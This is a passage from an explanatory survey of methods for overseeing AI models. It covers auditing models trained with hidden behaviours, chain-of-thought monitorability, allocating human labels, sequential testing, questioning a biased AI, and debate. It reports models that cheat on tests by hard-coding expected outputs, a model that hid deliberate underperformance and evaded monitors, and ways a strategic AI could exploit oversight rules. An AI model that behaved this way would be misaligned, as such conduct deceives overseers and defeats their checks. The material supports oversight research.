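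Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. On one model that opposed AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. Prefilling with a helper revealed it in 15.

The agent also had trouble interpreting what the tools showed. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to programming contest input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A probe avoids this difficulty because its developer has already chosen what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has to come up with the right hypothesis, and more data about the model may not help with that.

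These experiments don't show that internal access has little value in general. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier auditing game. But artificial behaviours can leave unusually clear traces in activations, so the internal tools should have done better here than they would against aims a model picked up gradually. For now, an overseer with a small budget should probably spend it on varied prompts and control over the text before general-purpose internal tools. No method did well on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. The best tool beat ordinary chat by only 2.1 points on those models.

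### The written chain of thought

A model's chain of thought gives an overseer a partial view of how the model reached its answer. Reading it takes no special tools, but the model may leave out whatever the overseer would object to. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, which uses the term monitorability for the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

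OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of Astra, acknowledges that monitorability has fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Besides hiding deliberate underperformance, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports lower monitorability than Sol's across most output lengths, so the fall isn't simply a result of Astra writing less.

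OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that can't hide its reasoning has to write down the steps of a hard problem where a monitor can see them. It also stresses that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade.

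In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but lower monitorability makes flag counts harder to interpret. If two models misbehave equally often, but a monitor that relies on their reasoning catches 80% of the first model's misbehaviour and 40% of the second's, the second model will receive half as many flags.

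A change in how models work could also reduce what overseers can read. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each written word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until models reason in a form that people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

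OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Developers could still probe the activations of a model whose reasoning was unreadable. But the AuditBench results suggest that current tools for reading internals couldn't replace readable reasoning when an overseer doesn't know what to look for.

### Dividing human labels among tasks

So far the overseer has used human reviews to find individual bad outputs. It may instead want to know how well a model performs on each of many tasks. An AI grader can score every output cheaply, but its accuracy varies from task to task, so the overseer needs some human labels to correct the scores. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) shows how to allocate these labels better than the simplest plan, which gives every task the same number.

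What matters for each task is how much the human labels still vary after the overseer has made the best use of the AI's scores. If Y is the human label and Z the AI's score, this remaining variance is

A = Var(Y − λZ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes A as small as possible. A is small if the AI tracks human judgement closely or if people nearly always give the same label. With n labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is about A/n, so another label reduces it by about A/n². A budget does the most good when the next label would be equally useful everywhere, which requires n to be proportional to √A. If tasks also differ in importance w and in cost per label c, n should be proportional to √(wA/c). The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the basic rule in 1934.

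For example, suppose an overseer has 100 labels for two equally important tasks, one with A = 0.04 and the other with A = 0.36. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so the tasks should get 25 and 75 labels. The total error is then 0.0064, compared with 0.008 if each task gets 50. An overseer who divided the labels equally would need 125 to get the error down to 0.0064.

The overseer doesn't know A in advance but can learn it while spending the budget. Each human label improves the estimate for its task and shows how far off the AI's score was. After each label, Ye and colleagues' method estimates every A, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and chooses the task where another label seems most valuable for its cost. The allowance matters because a difficult task can look easy after a few lucky labels. As the budget grows, the method's results quickly approach those of an overseer that knew every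 A from the start.

In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the method's expected error was 3.4% above the lowest possible, compared with 36.4% for equal division. The method matched the accuracy of equal division with up to 22.7% fewer labels. In a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, where a language model predicted each person's answers from a profile, the method reduced the number of labels needed by at most 4.5%.

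The smaller figure shows that the gain can be small even when questions differ considerably. The survey questions' values of A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, a factor of ten. The rule uses the square root of A, so the hardest question should get only about three times as many labels as the easiest, and dividing the labels equally isn't far wrong. The gains grow when importance and cost vary too. In scenarios that the researchers constructed to combine all three differences, their method reduced the error by up to 40%. An overseer of AI systems may well face such differences, since a mistake in a security patch matters far more than one in a summary. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has a separate theoretical argument against covering all tasks uniformly.

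The rule works less well for rare disasters. If a task goes badly once in 10,000 outputs, its first 50 labels will almost certainly all be good, and the task will look easy. A strategic AI could also exploit the rule by behaving predictably wherever it wanted less attention. An overseer can partly correct for this by giving dangerous tasks a high weight w or a guaranteed minimum number of labels, regardless of early results.

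### Deciding when to stop checking

Sometimes the overseer only needs a yes or no. Suppose it will deploy a model if 1% of its outputs are bad but not if 5% are. In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that lets the overseer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The overseer tracks how much more likely the results so far would be if 5% of outputs were bad than if 1% were. Each bad output multiplies this ratio by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each good one multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). To keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the model at about 5% each, the overseer rejects it when the ratio rises above 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls below 1/19. Two bad outputs among the first eight are enough to reject the model, and 72 good ones in a row are enough to accept it.

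*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a cheap AI judge to this test. For each output, the policy can ask the AI, ask a person, or ask the AI and then decide whether a person should check its verdict. An unchecked AI verdict still counts as evidence, but only as much as the judge's known error rates justify.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. Most flags are false alarms, so a flag multiplies the ratio by only 1.3. If a person then checks the flagged output, the ratio is multiplied by a further 3.9 if the output is bad and falls by about a quarter if it is good. An unflagged output is almost certainly good, and having a person confirm this lowers the ratio by only half a percent. Human checks are far more useful on flagged outputs here, though this could change with a different judge.

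Ham and colleagues derive a minimum cost for any test of this kind and prove that their policy comes close to it when the permitted error rates are very small. In simulations that varied the price of human review, the policy cost up to 36.4% less than the cheaper alternative of using only people or only the AI. In simulations that tightened the error limits, it cost up to 39.2% less. It saved the most when human review was cheap enough to use sometimes but too expensive to use for everything.

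To use the policy, the overseer needs to know how often the judge errs. If these error rates are unknown, the overseer can estimate them by having both the judge and a person label a pilot sample, and then allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. But the pilot sample has to resemble later outputs. If the model under test learns to write outputs that the judge mistakenly approves, the pilot error rates will no longer apply, and the test could accept a model that it should reject.

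## Questions and answers over several rounds

An overseer can often save effort by asking for what it needs instead of reading whatever the AI writes. Suppose an AI knows whether each of 1,000,000 lines of code is safe, and the overseer needs to know about one line, but the AI doesn't know which. Without a question from the overseer, the AI must report on every line, which takes 1,000,000 bits. If the overseer asks first, it takes 20 bits to name the line, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and one more bit to answer. In general, a report on n yes-or-no facts needs n bits, while a question and its answer need about log₂(n) + 1.

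No compression scheme avoids this if every combination of facts is possible. Any two combinations differ on at least one line. If the AI sent the same message for both, an overseer who needed that line would get it wrong in one of the two cases, so the AI needs a different message for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Even if the overseer accepts being right only 90% of the time, the report needs at least 531,000 bits when all combinations are equally likely.

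### When asking first saves nothing

The saving depends on the overseer knowing something the AI doesn't. If the AI already knew which line mattered, it could send the one useful bit unprompted, and the question would waste 20 bits. Asking also saves nothing if the overseer needs to know about every line.

Some questions are too long to send in full. An overseer might ask, "Did you change any of the files on my list?" If the list has five files out of a million, naming them takes about 100 bits. But if the list can be any selection from n files, naming it takes n bits. Complexity theorists have proved that in the worst case no conversation can answer this question with much less than n bits, however many rounds it has, even if occasional wrong answers are allowed.

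The saving from any conversation is also limited. Fadel and Segal (2009) show in *The communication cost of selfishness* how to turn a conversation of b bits into a single round. Each party submits a complete plan of what it would say after every possible message from the other, and together the plans take at most 2ᵇ − 1 bits. For the 21-bit exchange above, that is about 2.1 million bits, so the saving in this example is close to the largest possible.

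### What a question gives away

Spot checks deter lying because the AI must submit its report before it learns which claims the overseer will check. With a question, the AI learns what matters before it answers. This is harmless if the AI is honest, but a biased AI can use the information.

Fadel and Segal illustrate this with a manager and an expert. The manager wants one of k results, and the expert knows which of k actions produces each result but privately prefers some actions to others. If the expert is honest, the manager names the result and the expert names the action. This exchange takes 20 bits when k is 1,000. A selfish expert would name the action it likes best. For example, an AI asked which configuration change will fix a slow server might name one that also widens its own permissions.

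The manager can avoid this by asking for the whole table of results and actions before revealing which result it wants. If it is equally likely to want any of the results, it is equally likely to take each action whatever table the expert submits, so the expert gains nothing by lying. The table takes about 8,500 bits. Fadel and Segal prove that any procedure that keeps the expert honest needs at least about 0.41k bits for large k, or roughly 400 here, even if the manager can pay the expert. The number of bits needed to keep a selfish expert honest therefore grows at least in proportion to k, rather than with the logarithm of k, as it does when the expert is already honest.

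This result assumes that payments can depend on what the parties say but not on whether the chosen action worked. An overseer who can test the server afterwards and impose a real penalty may be able to ask the short question safely. The table also has a weakness, because it leaves the expert indifferent between honesty and lying. If an AI guesses that the overseer will probably ask about slow servers, it gains by listing its favourite action in that entry. An overseer who relies on hiding their purpose therefore needs to be hard to predict.

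#### The cost of working out payments

Honesty can also require extra communication because the designer needs more information to set the right payments. Suppose Alice values an object at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Bob values it at some number between 0 and 5. Alice states her value, which takes two bits, and Bob says whether his is higher, which takes one. Those three bits are enough to give the object to whoever values it more.

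But suppose Alice must have no reason to lie even if she learns Bob's value. Her price then has to depend on his value, which he never stated. With a fixed price of 2.5 or less, she would claim a value of 4 when hers is 3 and Bob's is 3.5. With a higher fixed price, she would claim a value of 1 when hers is 2 and Bob's is 1.5, to avoid buying at a loss. No three-bit procedure works here, but a five-bit one does. If honesty only has to be Alice's best choice on average, no extra bits are needed, because the designer can charge her the average of the values Bob might have below her bid.

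Fadel and Segal proved that the extra communication is at most exponential, but they didn't know whether the stricter kind of honesty ever requires that much. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, later found cases with only two parties in which the increase is exponential.

Aligning the parties' incentives takes little extra communication when the goal is to maximise their total benefit. At the end of the conversation, each party states how much it values the outcome and receives a payment equal to the sum of the values the others stated. Everyone then wants the outcome with the highest total. To use this method, an overseer would have to give the AI a reward it cares about as much as its own aims, and an overseer who could do that would already have solved most of the elicitation problem.

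### Getting more from a biased AI in two rounds

An overseer can also use several rounds to learn more from an AI whose bias makes any single report vague. In the running example with b = 0.1, the AI wants the action θ + 0.1. With a single report, it can credibly tell the overseer only whether θ is above 0.3, and the overseer's expected loss is 0.0308.

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that a longer exchange with some shared randomness can do better. With b = 0.1, one such conversation goes as follows:

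- The AI says whether θ is below 0.2. If it is, the overseer chooses 0.1 and the conversation ends.
- If θ is above 0.2, the two sides draw lots. With probability 4/9 they stop talking and the overseer chooses 0.6, the middle of the remaining range.
- With probability 5/9 they continue, and the AI says whether θ is below 0.4. The overseer then chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

The case θ = 0.2, where the AI wants the action 0.3, shows why it answers the first question honestly. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If it says "above", it has a 5/9 chance of getting 0.3 and losing nothing, and a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6 and losing 0.09. The average loss is also 0.04, so the AI is indifferent at this point. At θ = 0.15, it would falsely say "above" to get 0.3 if it were sure of the second question, but the risk of getting 0.6 deters it.

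The overseer's expected loss falls by less than 3%, to 0.0300. With b = 0.05, the best two-round conversation improves on a single report by less than 1%. More rounds don't help in these cases. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) note in *Straight Talk* that this kind of two-round exchange is the best possible conversation for any b up to 1/8.

Two rounds can also convey information when a single report can't. With b = 0.3, the AI can first report whether θ lies between about 0.04 and 0.97. If θ is outside that range, the two sides draw lots, and about a quarter of the time the AI then reports which end θ is at. This lowers the loss from 0.083 to 0.079. Conversations like this work for biases up to 1/√8 (about 0.354), while a single report is useless above 0.25. Chen and colleagues prove that, for biases between 1/8 and 0.354, each further round improves the best conversation within the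 class they study.

Neither side may control the lottery, so they can each name a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same time, add the two, and divide by 9. If the remainder is 4 or less, they continue. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't change the odds. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart used such jointly controlled lotteries in their 2003 general theory of long conversations. In some examples, no fixed number of rounds achieves everything that unlimited talk can.

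This would be hard to do with a real AI. After the lottery ends the conversation, the overseer still wants to know whether θ is below 0.4, so the scheme works only if both sides treat any further talk as meaningless. Both must also know b and have settled on the same scheme. Chen and colleagues write that most economists think of long cheap talk as "admirable, but knife-edge". The more practical lesson may be that an AI can have reason to answer a first question more honestly when it doesn't know whether a second will follow.

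### Choosing what the AI knows and what to ask

The overseer gains much more if it can control what the AI finds out. Suppose the AI with b = 0.1 learns only which quarter of the range contains θ. If θ is in the lowest quarter, the AI expects it to be 0.125 on average and wants the action to be 0.225. An honest report leads to an action of 0.125 and a false one to 0.375 or more, so the AI does better by being honest. The same holds for the other quarters. The loss is 0.0052, the same as with an unbiased AI that can send four messages, and about a sixth of the loss when this AI knows θ exactly. Knowing less makes the AI more honest because it can no longer exaggerate by a small amount.

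Economists have extended this idea to several rounds. The overseer chooses a test, the expert privately sees the result and reports it, and the overseer chooses the next test. With a well-chosen sequence, the advantage over a single report grows without limit as the bias shrinks. An overseer could use this approach when handing the AI documents in stages for analysis, but not when asking about the AI's own aims or abilities, which the AI may already know.

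An overseer can also ask a question that the AI's bias doesn't affect. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. Similarly, suppose an AI has written two patches and wants the overseer to deploy either of them. Each patch, and the option of keeping the old code, has a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Only the AI knows the values of the patches, and only the overseer knows the value of the old code. If the overseer asks whether a patch is good, the AI always says yes. If the overseer asks which patch is better, the AI has no reason to lie, and its answer makes both sides better off and raises the chance of deployment from 1/2 to 2/3.

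But this honesty also depends on the AI being indifferent. Wolitzky points out that such results may not hold if the sender's preferences change slightly. If the AI slightly prefers one patch for its own reasons, its answer may reflect that preference instead of the quality of the patches.

### Agreement by conversation

Researchers have also studied how long honest, unbiased parties must talk before they agree. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

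People can reach this point by repeatedly stating their estimates. Suppose a patch is in one of four equally likely states and is safe only in states 1 and 4. The AI knows only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. The overseer knows only whether it is state 4. The true state is 1.

The AI says that the patch is safe with probability 1/2, which tells the overseer nothing, since the AI would say the same for either pair. The overseer says 1/3, which rules out state 4. The AI says 1/2 again. It would now have said 0 if the state were 3, so the overseer narrows the state to 1 or 2 and also says 1/2.

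Two parties can agree without having shared what they know. Suppose the AI and the overseer each see a separate coin toss, and a software patch is safe if the tosses match and unsafe otherwise. Each estimates a probability of 1/2 that the patch is safe, so they agree immediately, although they could work out the answer by sharing their results. An overseer who stops once the estimates agree may therefore miss information it needs.

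#### How long agreement takes

Aumann's theorem gives no bound on how long the conversation might last. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. That is about 100 bits for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01, up to a constant factor. The bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

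While people still disagree, someone's next statement will surprise the listener and shift their estimate. The average square of an estimate between 0 and 1 rises as the person learns more, but it cannot exceed 1. A message that shifts the listener's estimate by ε adds about ε² to that average, so there can be only about 1/ε² such shifts.

In 2025, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth published protocols that don't require the parties to be perfectly rational or have a common prior. An AI makes a prediction, a person agrees or responds, and the AI revises its prediction. Each party's predictions must be calibrated, which is a much weaker requirement than perfect rationality. Events that a party gives a 70% chance must happen about 70% of the time, including when its predictions are grouped by what the other party has just said. In one version, the person names only the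 action they would take given what they currently know, and the number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes.

An overseer can test whether an AI is well calibrated on past cases whose outcomes the overseer knows, but it can't test whether the AI reasons perfectly. Because calibration is an average over many cases, an AI that was accurate on a million routine predictions and misleading on ten dangerous ones would still look well calibrated unless someone examined the dangerous ones separately.

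### Many people and many objectives

Real oversight may involve several people and several AIs who need to agree about helpfulness, honesty, privacy and other objectives. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's analysis to N agents and M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible situations, called states. The agents succeed if, for every objective, all their expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. Their priors may differ, and ν measures by how much.

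Nayebi proves the following bounds, each up to a constant factor:

| Setting | Communication |
|---|---|
| Any protocol, in the worst case | at least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Protocols that build a common prior in a particular way, with no single bit changing beliefs abruptly | at least MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] bits in the worst case |
| Nayebi's own protocol, with perfectly rational agents | at most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

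In the second row, agents with different priors may need an amount of communication proportional to the number of states, D. If each state is a different 100-bit input, D is 2¹⁰⁰, and a protocol that needed that much communication could not finish.

The bounds get much worse when the agents have limited computing power. They can no longer calculate what a statement implies about the speaker's knowledge, so they estimate it by repeatedly sampling what the speaker might have believed. The time this takes can grow exponentially with D. In Nayebi's example, two agents share a prior and a single objective, ε and δ are both 1/2, and the agents must roughly pass for ideal reasoners. His formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits.

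Rare events cause a related problem. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' priors differ by only ν, yet this kind of protocol needs on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. An overseer who reviews outputs at random likewise needs many samples to find rare failures.

Nayebi's practical conclusions are that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode every human value, and that overseers should concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of covering everything equally, since finite samples can't cover a large space of situations. For example, a model might handle passwords in one case in 1,000, fail in one in 1,000 of those cases, and never fail elsewhere. A random sample of all its work would then average one failure per million cases, while a sample of password cases would average one per thousand.

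#### What the bounds assume

The conclusion about safety-critical cases seems sound, but it follows mostly from the arithmetic of rare events, not from the agreement theorems. It also holds only if the overseer knows which cases are dangerous. If the failures had nothing to do with passwords, the second sample would be no better than the first.

Ignoring the unknown constant, the general lower bound for two agents who want to agree on a million objectives to within 0.01 is also modest, at about 27 million bits, or roughly three megabytes. Computers can exchange that in seconds. The bound is a serious obstacle only if a person has to supply the bits, because answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds, day and night, would take more than eight years. Nayebi's warning about exponential communication applies when the number of objectives is itself exponentially large.

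The bound also concerns the hardest case Nayebi could construct. People's judgements about a million situations usually have patterns, and an AI that learns a pattern doesn't need a separate conversation about each situation. Nayebi acknowledges this and recommends protocols that use these patterns.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds can be wide. For two agents and one objective, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the general lower bound is 13 bits, while the upper bound is about 1.3 million messages, not counting the term that depends on D. Nayebi calls his bounds closely matched for some classes of protocol, but his use of the phrase allows for a large polynomial difference. The astronomical figure for agents with limited computing power is also an upper bound, on the time one method takes. It suggests that the method is impractical, but doesn't show that agreement requires that many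 steps.

Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". The proofs show that some rare situations will go unexamined. Reward hacking also requires that the scoring be wrong in those situations and that the AI find and exploit them. That is plausible for a capable AI under strong pressure to score well, but the proofs don't establish it.

Finally, the analysis assumes that the agents report their beliefs honestly. Nayebi argues that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder, so the lower bounds still apply. But the protocols guarantee nothing if one agent lies. An AI could also agree with the overseer about every objective and then act differently.

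### A budget for questions

The theory gives little idea of how much a few questions help in ordinary work. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this with the roles reversed, so that an AI agent asks and a user holds the private information. They tested eight language models on four kinds of customer-service task. Another model played the user, who started with a vague request and revealed preferences only when asked.

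Zhang and colleagues scored each question by how much of the user's attention it takes. A question scores one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary, for instance because the user has already answered it. A language model rated the questions. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators who expressed a preference found the one with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time.

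Without a limit, the agents scored an average of 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks. Limiting the number of questions had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points of reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column matters because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points. Agents limited to a single question keep 86% of the total reward but lose half of the roughly 14 points that asking adds. Questions beyond the third still added reward, but only 1.8 points per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions.

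Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%, so a fixed limit worked much better than an instruction. The quality of the questions also varied greatly between models. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

The researchers also had the agents review each question before asking it. When the agents could consult a record of the user's earlier answers, the review reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Without that record, the review discarded good questions along with bad ones. Asking few questions can leave a lot undiscovered. In the shopping tasks, users had about seven unstated requirements on average, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them.

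These users were simulated, and how readily they volunteered information affected the results. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised the reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the original instructions, which made them more forthcoming. The users also had no reason to mislead the agent, so an overseer questioning a biased AI should expect to learn less from each question and may need to use some of its budget to check the answers.

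### When the AI's private information changes

An overseer that works with the same AI for months needs repeated reports, because the AI's abilities, information and perhaps aims can change. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* extends the static framework of Bergemann and colleagues to this setting. In each period, the AI reports its current type, may learn more, and chooses an action that the overseer might not observe. The overseer commits in advance to rules for how each period's reports and evidence will affect the AI's future permissions and rewards.

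The overseer can use these future permissions as another incentive for honesty, since a lie that benefits the AI today may leave evidence that leads the overseer to restrict its access later. As with any penalty, this works only if the AI cares about losing access and expects the overseer to follow the rules.

The paper proves a dynamic version of the revelation principle, so the overseer can still consider only rules that make honesty and obedience the AI's best choice in every period.

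The model also includes a reason to give an AI more freedom over time. To discourage some types of AI from imitating others, the overseer may have to give certain types less freedom than would otherwise be best. What the AI knew at the start becomes less relevant as its type changes. If half of any initial difference between types disappears each month, the restriction needed for this purpose also halves each month. But the overseer may need other restrictions because it can't see what the AI does, and those don't necessarily shrink. Overall restriction might stay the same or increase.

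## Debate between two AIs before a judge who reads little

An overseer with time for only a few checks needs to know where to look, but an AI has no reason to point out its own mistakes. In a debate, two AIs take opposite sides of a question, and a judge picks the winner after reading a small part of what they wrote. Each AI gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge can leave most of the searching to them. How much the judge learns depends heavily on the debate's rules.

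### Who should speak first

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treat a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed speakers who want opposite decisions. They compare a single speaker with two who speak at once and two who speak in turn.

Suppose five facts bear on whether to deploy a software patch. Each is equally likely to favour or oppose deployment, so there are 32 possible combinations. The overseer wants to follow the majority but has time to verify only two facts. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, know all five. Alice always argues for deployment and Bob always argues against it, and neither can fake a fact.

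If only Alice speaks, the overseer can accept the patch when she shows that two of the first three facts, or both of the last two, are favourable. Any three favourable facts include such a pair, so the overseer accepts every patch that deserves it. It also wrongly accepts four patches that have only two favourable facts, and these four mistakes in 32 cases are the fewest that any rule for a single speaker can achieve.

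Letting both AIs speak doesn't always help. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one fact at the same time. The overseer could arrange the five facts in a circle and rule that Alice wins unless Bob's fact is one of the next two after hers. In ten of the 32 cases, neither AI has a fact that is sure to win. Each has to guess what the other will show, and the wrong side wins half of these cases on average. That makes five mistakes, one more than when only Alice speaks.

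The overseer does better if Alice shows a fact first and Bob replies with one of his, under the following rule:

| Fact Alice shows | Replies that win for Bob |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

There are now only three mistakes. Alice wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 favour her or when only facts 3 and 4 do, and she wrongly loses when only facts 1, 3 and 5 do.

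The rule works because the overseer also learns from the reply Bob doesn't give. All five facts matter equally to the decision, but fact 2 rebuts fact 1 and fact 4 doesn't. If Alice shows fact 1 and Bob answers with fact 4, he must have lacked fact 2, so fact 2 favours Alice. The overseer has then learned three facts by verifying two. An overseer who only weighed the two verified facts against each other would call every such debate a draw.

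When the debaters speak in turn, the overseer makes at least three mistakes across the 32 cases. In ten of the cases, exactly three facts favour Alice, so she should win. If only one reply defeats an opening fact, that opening wins her at most three of these ten cases, along with one case she should lose. If two replies defeat it, it wins her at most one of the ten and none that she should lose. With two openings of the first kind and three of the second, the best possible result is that she wins nine of the ten and two cases she should lose, which makes three mistakes. Other combinations produce at least as many.

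### Measuring what each side could have said

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, apply a similar idea to debates in which both sides have plenty of evidence. A politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 historical increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. Two economists with opposing aims know all 40 cases, but the politician can verify only four from each economist.

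Both economists can easily supply four examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone. But the politician can add an arbitrary requirement unrelated to wages, such as a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to meet it.

Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of the following kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. The politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible selections of four examples and announces that a marked selection beats an unmarked one. When both are marked, the politician follows a table of winners drawn up at random beforehand. The stronger side can choose its four examples in 35,960 ways and the weaker side in only 70, so the stronger side will have about 162 marked selections on average and the weaker side will usually have none. If the weaker side does have one, the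 stronger side can almost certainly find a marked selection that beats it.

This requires each economist to know what the other could say. If they don't know this, the politician can publish a random ranking of all selections and let the highest-ranked one win. The weaker side then wins 70 times in 36,030 (about 0.2%). In general, the error under a ranking falls in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options, and Heckett and Conitzer construct cases where no rule can make it fall faster.

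The full table of winners in this example has about 65 million rows and as many columns, so two AIs might cope with such rules better than people would. Designing the rules can also be hard, since deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-hard. A more basic limitation is that these rules identify the side with more evidence to choose from, so they lead to the right decision only if the side that is right has more evidence that passes the overseer's checks.

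### Pointing to the flaw

In these debates, the judge verifies a few facts and infers the rest. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a more ambitious form. One AI makes a claim that is too complicated for the judge to check. The other points to the part it thinks is wrong, the first defends that part, and they continue until the dispute is about something the judge can settle directly.

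For example, Alice may have written a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob objects to a step that calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

This narrowing takes few rounds. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a computation with 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. She states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, so Bob picks a half that does, and Alice states the contents of memory at its midpoint. They repeat this until, after 40 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

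Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this kind of argument to show that a judge with limited computing power can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Many of these problems would take far too long to solve directly by any known method.

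### How much the judge must read

A debate about a trillion-step computation can still have a long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of it the judge needs to read. They take a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they write messages in turn. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each after seeing the last. The debate query complexity of the question counts only the bits the judge reads, however long the transcript is. It is the smallest number that lets the judge always reach the right answer, as long as the honest debater plays well.

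Suppose the answer can be computed by a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The debate then goes as follows. Alice, who argues for no, writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written "yes" there. The judge reads the gate number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

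log₂(s) + 3.

If the true answer is no, Alice can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no mistake to point to. If the true answer is yes, correct steps from the true input would lead to "yes", so Alice has to make a mistake somewhere to write "no" at the final gate. Bob wins by pointing to that mistake.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer and three of Alice's bits, 23 bits in all. Without Bob, an overseer who read about as many bits could check seven gates at random, but if only one gate were wrong, the overseer would find it only about once in 150,000 attempts. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge reads and doubles what Alice writes.

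Some questions need even less reading. Suppose a patch is acceptable if it passes test 1 or test 2, and also passes test 3 or test 4. Alice says it isn't acceptable and points to the second pair, claiming that the patch failed both tests. Bob points to test 4, which he says the patch passed. The judge reads one bit from each debater and the result of test 4. In general, the debaters can work through a circuit of AND and OR gates this way, with the judge reading one bit for each layer plus one for the input. This requires less reading than the first method when a circuit is large but shallow.

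#### The general result and its limits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to any question that a debate of reasonable length can decide before a judge with reasonable computing power. A circuit can carry out this judge's procedure too. The debaters hold their original debate, and then Alice writes out every step of the judge's procedure. Bob points to one step, and the real judge checks only that step. If the circuit needs at most nᶜ gates, where n is the input size and c is a constant, the judge reads c log₂(n) + 3 bits, so the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input size, or O(log n).

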